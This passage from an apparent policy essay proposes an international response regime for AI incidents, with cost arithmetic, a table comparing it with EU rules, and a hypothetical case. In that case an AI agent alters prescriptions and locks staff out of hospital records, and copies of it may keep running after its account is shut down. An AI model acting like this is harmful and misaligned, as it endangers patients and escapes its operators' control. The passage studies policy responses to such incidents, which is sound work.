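Another safeguard is to separate first aid from longer-term support. Suppose an emergency team costs $2 million, and a week's delay adds $50 million in damage if the incident is genuine. Sending the team immediately costs $2 million whether or not the alarm is genuine. Waiting a week to check costs nothing if the alarm is false and $52 million, including the team, if it is genuine. Sending the team immediately is therefore cheaper on average if the alarm has more than about a 4% chance of being genuine. For a $200 million rebuilding package with the same cost of delay,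 the chance would have to be above 80%.

First aid can thus be nearly unconditional, even if this encourages a good many false alarms, while longer-term support is worth checking first. The middle two columns of this table are proposals, and the last contains existing EU rules:

| | First aid | Longer-term support | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to decide** | 6 hours | 30 days | 48 hours for EU members |
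| **Proof that AI was the cause** | Not needed | Needed to bill a developer | Not needed |
| **Poor preparation** | Ignored | Reduces the share of costs covered | Can exclude a non-EU country |
| **Time limit** | 14 days | Set for each case | Optional for non-EU countries, at least 75 days |
| **Later check** | Short report | Compulsory audit | Report within two months, review by consent |

Unconditional first aid still carries some moral hazard, because a state might neglect to train its own emergency team. The 14-day limit keeps this risk small, since two weeks of help can't replace a permanent team.

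### A hospital emergency

Suppose a government reports that an AI agent is altering prescriptions and locking staff out of patient records in 12 of its 60 hospitals. All 12 are turning emergency patients away. The government suspects a model made by a company in a rival state, but a criminal gang or a faulty software update could also explain the failures.

The regime's duty officer calls the ambulance service, which confirms that 20% of emergency departments are closed. This is above the 10% threshold, so the officer approves initial aid that afternoon without consulting any member government. A team from a neutral country brings clean computers and helps staff restore records from backups. The team can start this work without knowing the cause. The regime also warns other members that their hospitals may be at risk.

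On Tuesday the team finds signs that the suspected model was involved. The rival state offers to send the company's engineers, who know the model better than anyone else. The government fears that the engineers would spy on its hospitals, and the rival fears that its company will be publicly blamed before anyone has the facts. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend private channels between governments for such situations. They also warn, citing Covid-19, that a public dispute over the cause can wreck cooperation.

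The two governments agree through such a channel that the engineers will stay at home. The neutral team sends them the times of the intrusions and the account details it has found. The company searches its logs while an observer from a third country watches, then shuts down the account the agent was using. No one hands over patient records or model weights.

This arrangement could fail because the company might hide evidence that the observer doesn't know to look for, and because shutting down one account won't stop copies running on other machines. If the engineers have to work inside the hospitals after all, they could work under supervision on a copy of the system that contains no real patient data. The government should be free to refuse the engineers without losing its initial aid, or it might hesitate to ask for help next time.

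By Friday the investigators may know the cause. If a gang used ordinary malware, the regime passes the case to the usual cybersecurity channels, and the government owes nothing for an honest mistake. If officials knew from the start that a botched update was the cause, the government should repay the cost of the help.

If an AI agent was responsible, the government can apply for longer-term support. Suppose rebuilding costs $40 million and the regime normally covers half. If an inspection the previous year found that the hospitals' backups fell below the standard, the regime covers only 40%, or $16 million, and the government pays $24 million instead of $20 million.

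The regime could then bill the company if the audit finds it at fault and its home state enforces the bill. But if the company repaid the government's whole $24 million, the government would face no penalty for poor backups. The government should therefore bear the extra $4 million itself, and the regime could bill the company for the other $20 million.
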